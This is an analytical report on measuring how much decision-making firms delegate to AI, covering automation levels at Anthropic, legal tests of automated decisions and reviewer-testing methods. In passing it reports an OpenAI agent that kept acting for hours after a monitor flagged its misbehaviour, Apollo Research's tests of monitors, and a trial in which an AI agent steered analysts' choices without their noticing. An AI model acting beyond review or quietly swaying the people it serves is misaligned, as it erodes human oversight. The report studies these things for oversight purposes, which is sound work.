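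The result depends heavily on *k*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Under a 50% cap on AI research work, Anthropic would be far over the limit if the cap counted work at AL3 or above, but well within it if the cap counted only work at AL4 or above.

If more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, then more than 64% was at exactly AL3. If a better model let staff stop closely directing half of that work, the AL4 share would rise from 26% to about 58%, while the share at AL3 or above wouldn't change. The rise since February could reflect a large change in how people work or a modest change in many tasks that were already close to the boundary.

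An average would hide these possibilities. If exactly 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and the rest was at AL2, the average level would be 3.16, or 63% of the way up the scale. Scoring AL2, AL3 and AL4 as 5%, 20% and 70% delegated would keep the levels in the same order but give an average of 31.5%.

The result also depends on how the index weights the nodes. With 15,000 tasks in 378 of the finest nodes, the average node has about 40 tasks. If each node counted equally, one with five tasks would count as much as one with 500. Counting each task equally would avoid this, but routine jobs that staff repeat many times a day could then dominate the total. Weighting by hours or computing power would give different figures.

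The task list comes from July, which also complicates the comparison with February. If Anthropic graded February's work against the same list, the comparison would leave out tasks that staff had stopped doing by July. That omission can't easily explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, but it might account for a change of two or three points.

Using Claude to grade Claude's role is an obvious weakness. Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Separating the investigator from the grader reduces careless errors, but related models may miss the same things. The investigator and the grader might both give Claude too much credit, because an agent usually logs its steps, while an engineer who explains an idea to a colleague over lunch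 leaves no record.

Some labels are easy to check independently. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared a model's classifications with automatic logs and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. But logs can show that code changed, not who led the work. To test the AL4 ratings, people who know the projects would have to grade a sample without seeing Claude's answers. Outside researchers from METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn, but they were assessing the pace of its research, and Anthropic heavily redacted their report (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

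The definition of the top level also seems to vary. Epoch AI's AL5 allows "little or no human involvement" in a single task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people. An agent that restarts failed training runs overnight could meet Epoch AI's definition but not Mint's. A company can therefore report 0% at AL5 for longer if it uses a stricter definition.

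At AL4, a person supervises and approves the AI's output, so the grade doesn't mean that AI made the final decision. The 26% is therefore closest to a share of work that AI drafted and a person approved, not a share of decisions. Pistillo and colleagues overstate what the figure shows when they take its rise to mean that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions such as safety assessments. Later in the report, they say that consequential decisions about whether to go ahead remain under human control.

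### What an aggregate can hide

Their warning that an overall share can hide a closed loop of AI improving AI is stronger, because very different arrangements could produce the same 26%.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 lines of research with six equal tasks each, and AI leads 156 of the 600 tasks, or 26%. AI could lead all the work in 26 lines and none in the others, or it could lead one or two tasks in every line. Companies don't automate at random. A team that trusts an agent with one task is likely to trust it with the next, and the tasks in some fields are easier to automate than others. AI will therefore probably lead all six tasks in a line more often than the roughly 1 in 3,200 lines expected by chance.

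Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is needed because, in the example above, AI could lead 26% of the tasks in each of the six categories whether the laboratory had 26 fully AI-led lines or none.

The flag would still need a rule for where one line of research ends and another begins. A company could combine an AI-led project with a neighbouring one run by people, and the flag would disappear. It would also disappear if a person kept one trivial task, such as writing the summary memo. A more robust rule would exclude trivial tasks and be based on who chooses the experiments, judges the results and decides what to do next.

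Comparing laboratories is even harder. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks but reports how often its agents succeed at each kind, not how far its staff let them lead. Staff might direct every step of the real work even when an agent succeeds at 80% of that kind of task in tests, while a less successful agent might run unsupervised because its mistakes are easy to fix.

Even accurate levels for every line of research would not show how much an agent can do with its freedom. An agent that makes existing code run faster on AI chips and one that designs the training of the next model could both be at AL4. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies also report how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without asking, and whether agents can access training runs and the tests used to evaluate new models.

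## How existing laws decide that a machine has decided

Several laws, most of them privacy laws, already contain a test of whether a person or a machine made a decision, and a regulator could use such a test to count delegated decisions. The laws need it because they give people rights, such as an explanation or an appeal to a human, when software makes an important decision about them. In the formula for a delegation share, such a test sets *a* to either 0 or 1.

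To compare the tests, suppose each applied to every claim at the insurer, although each law covers only certain kinds of decision.

| Test | Stream A | Stream B | Stream C | Share by number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" automated, read literally | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | 70% |
| California: no human involvement | Counts | Counts if reviewers don't analyse the claim | Doesn't count | 70% to 95% |
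| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Counts | Counts if the review isn't meaningful | Doesn't count | 70% to 95% |
| EU after the SCHUFA ruling: someone "draws strongly" on a score | Counts | May count if reviewers nearly always follow the draft | May count if adjusters nearly always follow a fraud score | 70% to 100% |
| Colorado: AI "materially influences" the decision | Counts | Counts | Counts if a fraud score has that much influence | 95% to 100% |
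| Australia: software is a key factor | Counts | Counts | Counts if a fraud score is a key factor | 95% to 100% |

The literal EU test gives every AI-drafted approval a weight of 0, while the Colorado and Australian tests give it a weight of 1. The insurer's share is therefore 70% under the EU test and 95% under the other two, even though it handles claims the same way.

### "Solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It prohibits such decisions unless the person consents or another exception applies, such as when a contract requires the decision.

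If "solely" is read literally, the rule is easy to avoid. If an employee had to click a button before the insurer paid or refused each phone claim, stream A would no longer be solely automated and the share would fall from 70% to zero. European regulators try to prevent this with guidelines that disregard token human involvement, but someone then has to decide which involvement is token.

Britain applies an even narrower test to its intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. Under this test, if a manager at the insurer could stop any phone claim before payment but never did, none of the 70,000 claims in stream A would count as entirely automated.

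### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) broadened the GDPR test in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that scoring wasn't decision-making, because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent decision.

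The Court disagreed. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. A person at the bank may still sign the refusal, but the score has largely determined the outcome.

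The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow the score for the score to count as an automated decision. As Verfassungsblog points out, it relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. Suppose a regulator took "almost all" to mean at least 95%. All 25,000 drafts in stream B would then count as automated if the insurer's reviewers accepted 96% of them, but none would if the reviewers accepted 94%.

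Applying the ruling to stream B would also extend it. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the Court worried that people would lose protection if the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA didn't have to. The insurer both drafts and approves its decisions, so it can't blame another company for the draft. A court might therefore just ask, as it ordinarily would, whether the reviewers are really involved in stream B's decisions.

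The ruling could even apply to the house fire claims in stream C. Suppose software bought from another firm flags 600 of the 5,000 claims as likely fraud, and the insurer's adjusters refuse 570 of those but give little weight to the scores on the other 4,400. Assuming stream B already counts in full, the insurer's share rises from 95% to 95.6% if only the flagged claims count, and to 100% if every scored claim counts. The SCHUFA case concerned what happened to people with low scores, so it doesn't settle which claims should count.

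### Meaningful involvement

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's general test has been whether there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. For example, a draft decision based on the claimant's predicted honesty relies on profiling much more than one based on a photograph of a broken boiler.

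Because the test concerns each decision, it can split stream B. If reviewers are meaningfully involved in a fraction *m* of their approvals, then

insurer's share = 70% + 25% × (1 − *m*)

If they properly consider one draft in five and approve the rest without doing so, the share is 90%. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure *m*, and the insurer's approval records might look the same in both cases.

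The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, cases in which human involvement is or isn't meaningful. If they specified that two minutes' review of an AI draft wasn't meaningful, every approval in stream B would count as automated.

The Act's rules for law enforcement bodies cover only significant decisions with an adverse effect. If the same limit applied to the insurer's claims, the share would be the same as the earlier one weighted by refusals, which was 18.9%, or 86.5% if no review in stream B were meaningful.

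California's rules are more specific about what a reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means using its output to make a decision without human involvement (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Decisions with a human reviewer are exempt only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Manatt, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*).

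An inspector could check a reviewer's training and authority in the insurer's files, but would find it harder to establish whether the reviewer analysed the claim. If reviewers in stream B read the draft but never open the claimant's photographs, they probably fail the test and the insurer's share is 95%.

California nearly adopted a much broader test. An earlier draft from the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Under that wording, stream B would almost certainly have counted, because its reviewers start from the software's proposed answer. Removing the phrase cut the insurer's likely share by up to 25 percentage points.

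### Influence on a human decision

Colorado, by contrast, uses a test based on influence. In May 2026 its governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI law. The new law gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm calls the statute narrower than the 2024 law, but the influence test is still much broader than a "solely" test. An AI draft that a reviewer approves in two minutes should easily meet it.

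The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The 2024 law never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler, its start date moved from February to June 2026 before the legislature replaced it.

In Australia, government agencies and most companies with a turnover above A$3 million must disclose in their privacy policies certain automated decisions made from 10 December 2026. The duty applies when software uses a person's data to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. It applies only if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

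The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), discussed the test in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (May 2026). According to the paper, software is "substantially" related to a decision if it is a key factor in a person's choice. A spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline counts if staff rely on the score to decide whom to answer first, but one that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth doesn't.

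In a harder example from the paper, a chatbot at an imaginary aged-care agency summarises each application and recommends whether the person is eligible, but a member of staff always makes the final decision. The OAIC asked the public whether this should count. Its final guidance came out on 30 September, and HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that human approval alone doesn't exempt a decision. Whether a decision counts also depends on how much the person relies on the software, whether they can override it and how closely it fits into the process. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports that AI output used in a significant decision will generally count unless people exercise extensive oversight and control; so two minutes per claim is unlikely to qualify.

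The Australian test could still leave out most of the insurer's claims, because a $200 phone claim may not be significant enough. The OAIC suggests that a decision may be significant for a child or vulnerable person even if it wouldn't be for others. The test could therefore cover one phone claim and exclude an identical one, so the insurer would need to know its customers' circumstances to count the claims covered. The EU test is simpler here, because European guidelines treat a decision that affects someone's rights under a contract as having a legal effect.

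Privacy policies also won't contain the numbers needed to calculate a share. An organisation must separately list the kinds of decision that software makes alone and the kinds it substantially informs, but it doesn't have to say how many decisions of each kind there are. The insurer could list phone claims under one heading and boiler claims under the other, and its policy would read the same if it decided ten phone claims a year instead of 70,000.

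### When firms apply the test themselves

The insurer knows far more about its reviewers than an outsider does, so it seems sensible to let the insurer decide whether a test applies. New York City tried this approach with employers in Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to commission an annual independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify candidates.

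A tool is covered if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives an AI score a weight of 34%, and the interview and the CV 33% each, the tool is covered. If the employer then swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the tool is no longer covered, though few candidates would get a different result.

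For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or used one and decided that it wasn't covered. An outsider can't tell which, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

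The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group, and US employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. A measure of delegation could miss the firms that delegate the most in the same way if firms judged for themselves whether they had to report.

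In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's law on hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates rarely know how the employer weighted a score.

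The OAIC met a similar problem in Australia when it reviewed 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. It examined the information they published under freedom of information law, which imposes an older disclosure duty than the one for privacy policies. Only 17% disclosed that they used automation in their decisions. Another 9% were probably using it without saying so, and the OAIC couldn't identify any use at the remaining 74%. The share of these agencies that automate decisions could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to all of them. The result doesn't prove that agencies were hiding anything, because some may never have used their authority.

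### Why a good test of rights can be a bad unit

A court can hear evidence about one refused claim and decide whether the refusal was automated. Measuring a delegation share means answering that question 100,000 times a year at the insurer alone, nearly always about decisions that nobody has challenged. A vague phrase such as "meaningful involvement" works tolerably well in court because a judge can look at the circumstances, but an insurer would have to turn it into a field on a form in its claims system.

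Laws that protect individuals also have good reason to err on the side of being too broad. If Australia's test covers a decision that a person really made, the result is an unnecessary line in a privacy policy. But if the same test is used to measure AI's share of decisions, each such mistake counts a human decision as AI's, and because the mistakes go in the same direction, they don't cancel out.

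A yes-or-no test, like a cut-off on a scale of automation levels, misses changes that don't cross its line. Suppose the insurer dismissed every reviewer in stream B and let the drafts take effect without review. Its share would stay at 95% under Colorado's test, because AI already materially influenced those claims. Suppose instead that it kept the reviewers but had AI draft every house fire decision for a person to approve in two minutes. Its share would stay at 70% under the literal EU test, because a person would still sign each decision. A regulator worried about people gradually losing control would want to detect both changes.

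These laws don't cover many of the decisions such a regulator cares about. Kulveit and colleagues want to track major corporate decisions, but privacy laws cover decisions about individuals and usually apply only when personal data is used. If AI closes a factory or chooses a supermarket's milk supplier, it may affect thousands of people without making a decision about any one of them. Other cases affect an individual but are still hard to count. The OAIC asked whether a job site's software had made a "decision" about a woman when it favoured men in showing an advertisement and she never saw it. It may be fair to give her a right to complain, but a count that included her case would also need to include every advertisement that the software didn't show to everyone.

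Like the EU's trading reports, these laws cover a lot of software that isn't AI. The CPPA removed references to AI from California's rules. This makes sense for a claimant challenging a refusal, but a regulator measuring delegation to AI would have to identify the AI separately.

Australia's disclosure format would be the easiest to turn into a statistic, because it already separates decisions that software makes alone from those it substantially informs. If organisations also had to disclose how many of each they made and which involved AI, the insurer would report 70,000 of the first kind and 25,000 of the second. The regulator could then choose its own approval weight instead of using the 0 or 1 built into a legal test.

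## Telling a real human approval from a nominal one

The insurer's delegation share, counted by number of claims, is 70% plus 25% times the approval weight for stream B. That weight is between 0.4 and 0.8 based on automation levels, 0.93 based on hours replaced, and either 0 or 1 for each claim under legal tests. None of these methods measures what reviewers do when a draft is wrong.

It is more useful to define the weight as the chance that the final decision follows the draft when the reviewer, working alone, would have decided differently. The weight is 1 for a reviewer who signs everything and 0 for one who reaches the same answer whatever the draft recommends, even if the software wrote the letter.

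An inspector might start with a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) shows what one could look like under the EU's AI Act. The checklist might cover whether the firm has warned reviewers about automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), trained them, and given them a stop button. The insurer could meet all of these requirements even if its reviewers approved every draft without reading it.

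Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with experiments that test whether reviewers detect bad outputs. Experiments give better evidence, but they need specialist staff, and their results may not carry over to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment if the checklist is inconclusive. But a checklist can't produce a weight, so measuring a delegation share requires some kind of test.

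Asking reviewers how much they rely on the software would be easy but unreliable. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

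### An experiment with 50 analysts

Pistillo and colleagues warn that formal human authorisation doesn't guarantee a human decision, and cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

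In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the data concerned an invented advice programme for farms, which the analysts could recommend expanding or ending. The analysts faced four analytical choices, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip set which answer the agent favoured. The agent then made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know that it had an assigned preference.

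The 86% figure overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time by chance. Suppose analysts follow the agent in a fraction *q* of choices and decide independently in the rest. Then

agreement = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2

and agreement of 86% gives *q* = 0.72. This matches the direct estimate in the paper, which found that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. As an approval weight, 0.72 would put the insurer's share at 88%. Using 0.86 by mistake would put it at 91.5%.

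The weight also varied by type of choice. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports 92% agreement on how to measure productivity but 81% on which farms the estimate should cover. The same formula gives weights of 0.84 and 0.62. A regulator should therefore hesitate to apply one firm-wide weight to decisions as different as boiler claims and staff dismissals.

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An inspector who interviewed them would have heard sensible reasons from people who sincerely believed they had made the decision themselves.

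The trial used one task and one AI model, and the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect, so agents in everyday use may have less influence. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a sound argument for a defensible method doesn't in itself mean giving up one's independence. That is a fair defence of the analysts, but it matters less for a delegation share, because a coin flip settled most of the choices whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it.

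### How long reviewers take

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect, because most claims systems already record when a reviewer opens a draft and when they approve it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each case in one set of claims reviews. At that speed, the reviewers in stream B would finish a year's 25,000 drafts in 8 hours and 20 minutes.

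A reviewer who approves an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds almost certainly hasn't made an individual decision, because nobody can read a claim that fast. A two-minute approval is harder to interpret. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 480 words in that time, which might be enough for a boiler claim but not for a disputed car accident. A regulator could set a minimum review time for each type of claim, based on how long it takes to read the documents, and count any faster approval as fully delegated.

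Review time has to be checked claim by claim, because the average can look adequate even when reviewers approve most drafts within seconds. If reviewers approve 24,000 of the drafts in five seconds each and spend 48 minutes on each of the other 1,000, the average is still two minutes. With a minimum of 30 seconds per claim, the 24,000 quick approvals count as delegated and the insurer's share is 94%.

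A long review time doesn't prove much either, since a draft can stay open while the reviewer is away. Even real effort doesn't guarantee independence. Analysts who used the agent in the trial took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for a separate group of 11 who chose to work without one. The hours-replaced formula gives AI a weight of 0.28, since it saved 25 of the 90 minutes, but this figure is rough because the two groups differed in experience. The coin flips gave a weight of 0.72, so the analysts mostly adopted the agent's preferences even though they typically spent over an hour on the work.

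The timing of a review also matters if the AI doesn't wait for it. In an incident Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The review led to the end of the run, but only two and a half hours after it began, and the agent could keep acting in the meantime. A delegation count should treat any irreversible action the AI takes before the review as a fully automated decision.

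### How often reviewers disagree

The override rate is the share of AI proposals that reviewers change or reject. It takes very little effort to collect, but it requires a rule for whether minor corrections, such as fixing a postcode, count as changes. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the proposals or that the proposals are good.

The rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how reviewers treat both wrong and sound drafts:

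override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers override, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts they override. The table uses invented figures to show three versions of stream B, each with an override rate of 1% and no false alarms.

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Overrides a year | Wrong drafts approved | Approval weight | Share by number |
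|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 250 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 5% | 20% | 250 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 50% | 2% | 250 | 12,250 | 0.98 | 94.5% |

The weight is 1 minus the catch rate. An inspector who had only the override rate would see 250 overrides each time and couldn't tell an excellent system from a terrible one.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using software called HART to assess whether suspects were likely to reoffend. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the software, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). The officers may have been deferring to HART, or they might have reached the same conclusions without it.

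Reviewers may also notice an error and still approve the decision. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. Either would keep their override rate low.

A high override rate isn't necessarily better. A reviewer who rejects 30% of drafts at random has a healthy-looking rate but makes the insurer's decisions worse. PYMNTS's *AI and Humans* describes a review of more than 100 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did well at creating content. People sometimes followed AI too readily and sometimes ignored good advice.

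The override rate is most useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 6% to 1% in a month when the software hasn't changed, the reviewers or the claims probably have. But the rate alone isn't enough to set the approval weight.

### Planting wrong drafts

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The insurer could take 400 claims that experienced staff have already settled, write a wrong draft for each, and mix these drafts into the reviewers' ordinary work over a year. It would then count how many the reviewers reject, and would need to intercept any they approve so that no one loses a claim because of the test.

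If reviewers catch 80 of the 400, the catch rate is 20% and the approval weight is 0.8. As an illustration, the insurer's share would then be

0.70 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 90%

With 400 planted drafts, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, which changes the share by only 1 point. With 100 drafts, the share could be off by 2 points. At 30 drafts an hour, reviewing the 400 takes about 13 hours, but preparing them at half an hour each takes another 200. A reviewer working at that rate would see a planted draft about every two hours.

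The test also helps interpret the override rate. If reviewers override 1% of real drafts, raise no false alarms and catch 20% of errors, the AI must be wrong in about 5% of drafts. The insurer would then be approving roughly 1,000 wrong drafts a year. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions, and the regulator knows the test samples' results but the laboratory doesn't.

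Research with deliberately wrong AI suggestions gives some reason to expect that reviewers will catch few of an AI's errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-generated ratings. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the ratings were wrong. TecnoAndroid reports on five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When participants saw wrong AI suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

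According to Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research planted failures in records of agents' work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that get past both the software and the people. Testing across all activity matters when reviewers see very little of it. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors they saw but saw only 1% of all errors, they would catch 0.8% of all errors.

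The result depends on which errors the tester plants. Reviewers might catch 95% of drafts with the wrong customer's name and 5% of drafts that misread an exclusion in the policy. A test with equal numbers of each would give a weight of 0.5, and a test with only misread exclusions would give 0.95. The insurer's own past mistakes are a natural source of errors, but somebody noticed those, so they are probably easier to catch than average. An outside examiner who drew errors from several insurers' appeals would at least stop each firm from choosing its own test errors.

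Reviewers can also game the test by rejecting everything, which would give the insurer a perfect catch rate. To prevent this, the regulator could subtract the false alarm rate:

approval weight = 1 − (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers reject 20% of wrong drafts and 4% of sound ones, the weight rises from 0.80 to 0.84. If they reject 20% of both, they can't tell the two apart and the weight is 1. Someone would have to independently decide a sample of the real drafts to establish which were sound.

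A more serious problem is that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the catch rate for planted errors probably overstates the rate for real ones. If reviewers catch 20% of errors during a test but 10% in an ordinary week, the true delegation share is 92.5%, not 90%. Testing all year round would reduce this gap, because reviewers would always know that a draft might be a test. It might also make them more careful, which would produce a real drop in the delegation share. The planted drafts would still have to look ordinary and arrive at unpredictable times, so that reviewers couldn't tell when they were being tested.

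### Deciding before seeing the draft

In another method, reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. The insurer can then count how often they switch to the AI's answer when the two differ. Suppose reviewers do this for 500 claims, differ from the AI on 60, and switch on 36 of those. The approval weight is then 0.6 and the insurer's share is 85%, give or take 3 points because the result depends on only 60 claims.

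At 30 minutes a claim, this sample takes 250 hours. Doing the same for every claim in stream B would take 12,500 hours, as long as deciding them all by hand, so the draft would save no time. The method therefore works for measurement on a small sample but takes too much time to use as a general safeguard.

The agent trial contains similar evidence. Some analysts had already stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Some people change their minds on reflection, so a fair measure should subtract those changes. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 points, which gives a weight of 0.53 instead of the 0.72 for all choices. Stating a view first may therefore have protected the analysts somewhat from the agent's influence, but the trial didn't randomly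 assign people to do so, and analysts with a view may already have been more confident.

A reviewer may also be right to switch to the AI's answer. For example, a reviewer might decide to pay a boiler claim, then reject it after the AI points out that the policy lapsed in March. An adjuster who has seen neither answer could decide the 60 disputed claims, to separate such cases from deference. If the adjuster sided with the AI in most of the cases where the reviewer switched, the weight of 0.6 would reflect useful advice as well as deference. The AI would still have changed the outcome, so the regulator would need to say whether its limit is meant to cover good advice.

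The exercise also changes the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who normally start from the software's draft have no first answer of their own to defend in ordinary work, so they may defer more there than in the exercise. During the exercise, they may also rush their first answer because they know the software's is coming.

### Withholding the draft at random

The most expensive of these methods is to withhold the draft from reviewers in a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with those in the rest. Kosuke Imai and co-authors ran a randomised trial of this kind in which judges received a risk score in some cases but not others. Random selection makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in decisions to the score.

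Comparing overall results isn't enough for an approval weight. If the software would refuse 20% of stream B claims and reviewers working alone would also refuse 20%, hiding the draft makes no difference to the refusal rate. But the two could be refusing different people. The insurer should therefore have the software draft every claim, hide some of the drafts from reviewers, and record how often the human decision matches the draft in each group. Then

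approval weight = (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) / (1 − agreement when hidden)

The denominator is the share of claims on which reviewers working alone would disagree with the AI. The numerator is how much that share falls when they see the AI's draft. The formula assumes that seeing a draft never makes a reviewer reject an answer they would otherwise have chosen.

Suppose the insurer hides 1,000 of the 25,000 drafts from its reviewers. The reviewers' decisions match 98% of the drafts they see and 85% of those they don't. The weight is the 13-point difference divided by the 15% of hidden drafts that don't match, or 0.87, and the insurer's delegated share is 91.7%. Hiding the drafts adds about 467 hours of work, because each of the 1,000 claims takes 30 minutes to review instead of two. The same formula gives 0.72 for the agent trial, where chance alone would have produced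 50% agreement.

The method has little evidence to work with when people and AI nearly always agree. If reviewers match 98% of the drafts whether they see them or not, the formula gives a weight of 0. But they disagree with the drafts on only 2% of claims, so a small error in either match rate could change the weight a lot. An insurer could also dismiss these reviewers without changing many outcomes, so its low weight would offer little reassurance.

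Calculating the results separately for each group of reviewers can also help. The Transmitter describes a comparison of 50 professional mammogram readers with and without computer-aided detection, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. An average could easily have hidden this, so a regulator that tested only whole departments might never learn that their best reviewers were deferring to the software.

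The agent trial went further than withholding advice by randomly changing which option the agent favoured. This gives a very clear measure of the agent's influence, and it was harmless because the farm programme was invented. An insurer couldn't do this to real claimants, because some would face an argument for refusal that had been chosen at random.

### Choosing the weight

The table compares the costs and results in the examples above. Each result is invented separately, so the differences don't show which methods tend to give higher weights.

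| Method | Extra staff time | Approval weight | Insurer's share by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time, 30-second minimum | Almost none | 0.96 | 94% |
| Override rate of 1% | Almost none | Anywhere from 0 to 0.98 | 70% to 94.5% |
| 400 planted errors | 213 hours | 0.80 | 90% |
| Deciding first, 500 claims | 250 hours | 0.60 | 85% |
| Withholding 1,000 drafts | 467 hours | 0.87 | 91.7% |

For most firms, a seeded-error test is probably the most useful check for the time it takes. It takes this insurer about a quarter as much time as the 833 hours its reviewers already spend on stream B, and it measures the failure a regulator has most reason to fear.

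A firm that has run no test needs a default weight, and 1 is a sensible choice. The EDPS recommends a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, which means the organisation should treat the system as if it operated on its own. With a default of 1, the insurer would report 95% until it produced evidence for a lower figure. This would give it a reason to pay for the test, whereas a default of 0 would reward it for not testing.

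A missed error doesn't always show deference, because some planted errors are so hard that a reviewer working without the draft would make the same mistake. The withholding formula can correct for this. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the planted wrong drafts, and a second group that decides the same claims without a draft gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The weight is then 30/50, or 0.6, instead of 0.8. The correction takes another 200 hours of work for 400 claims, so a regulator might reserve it for firms close to a limit.

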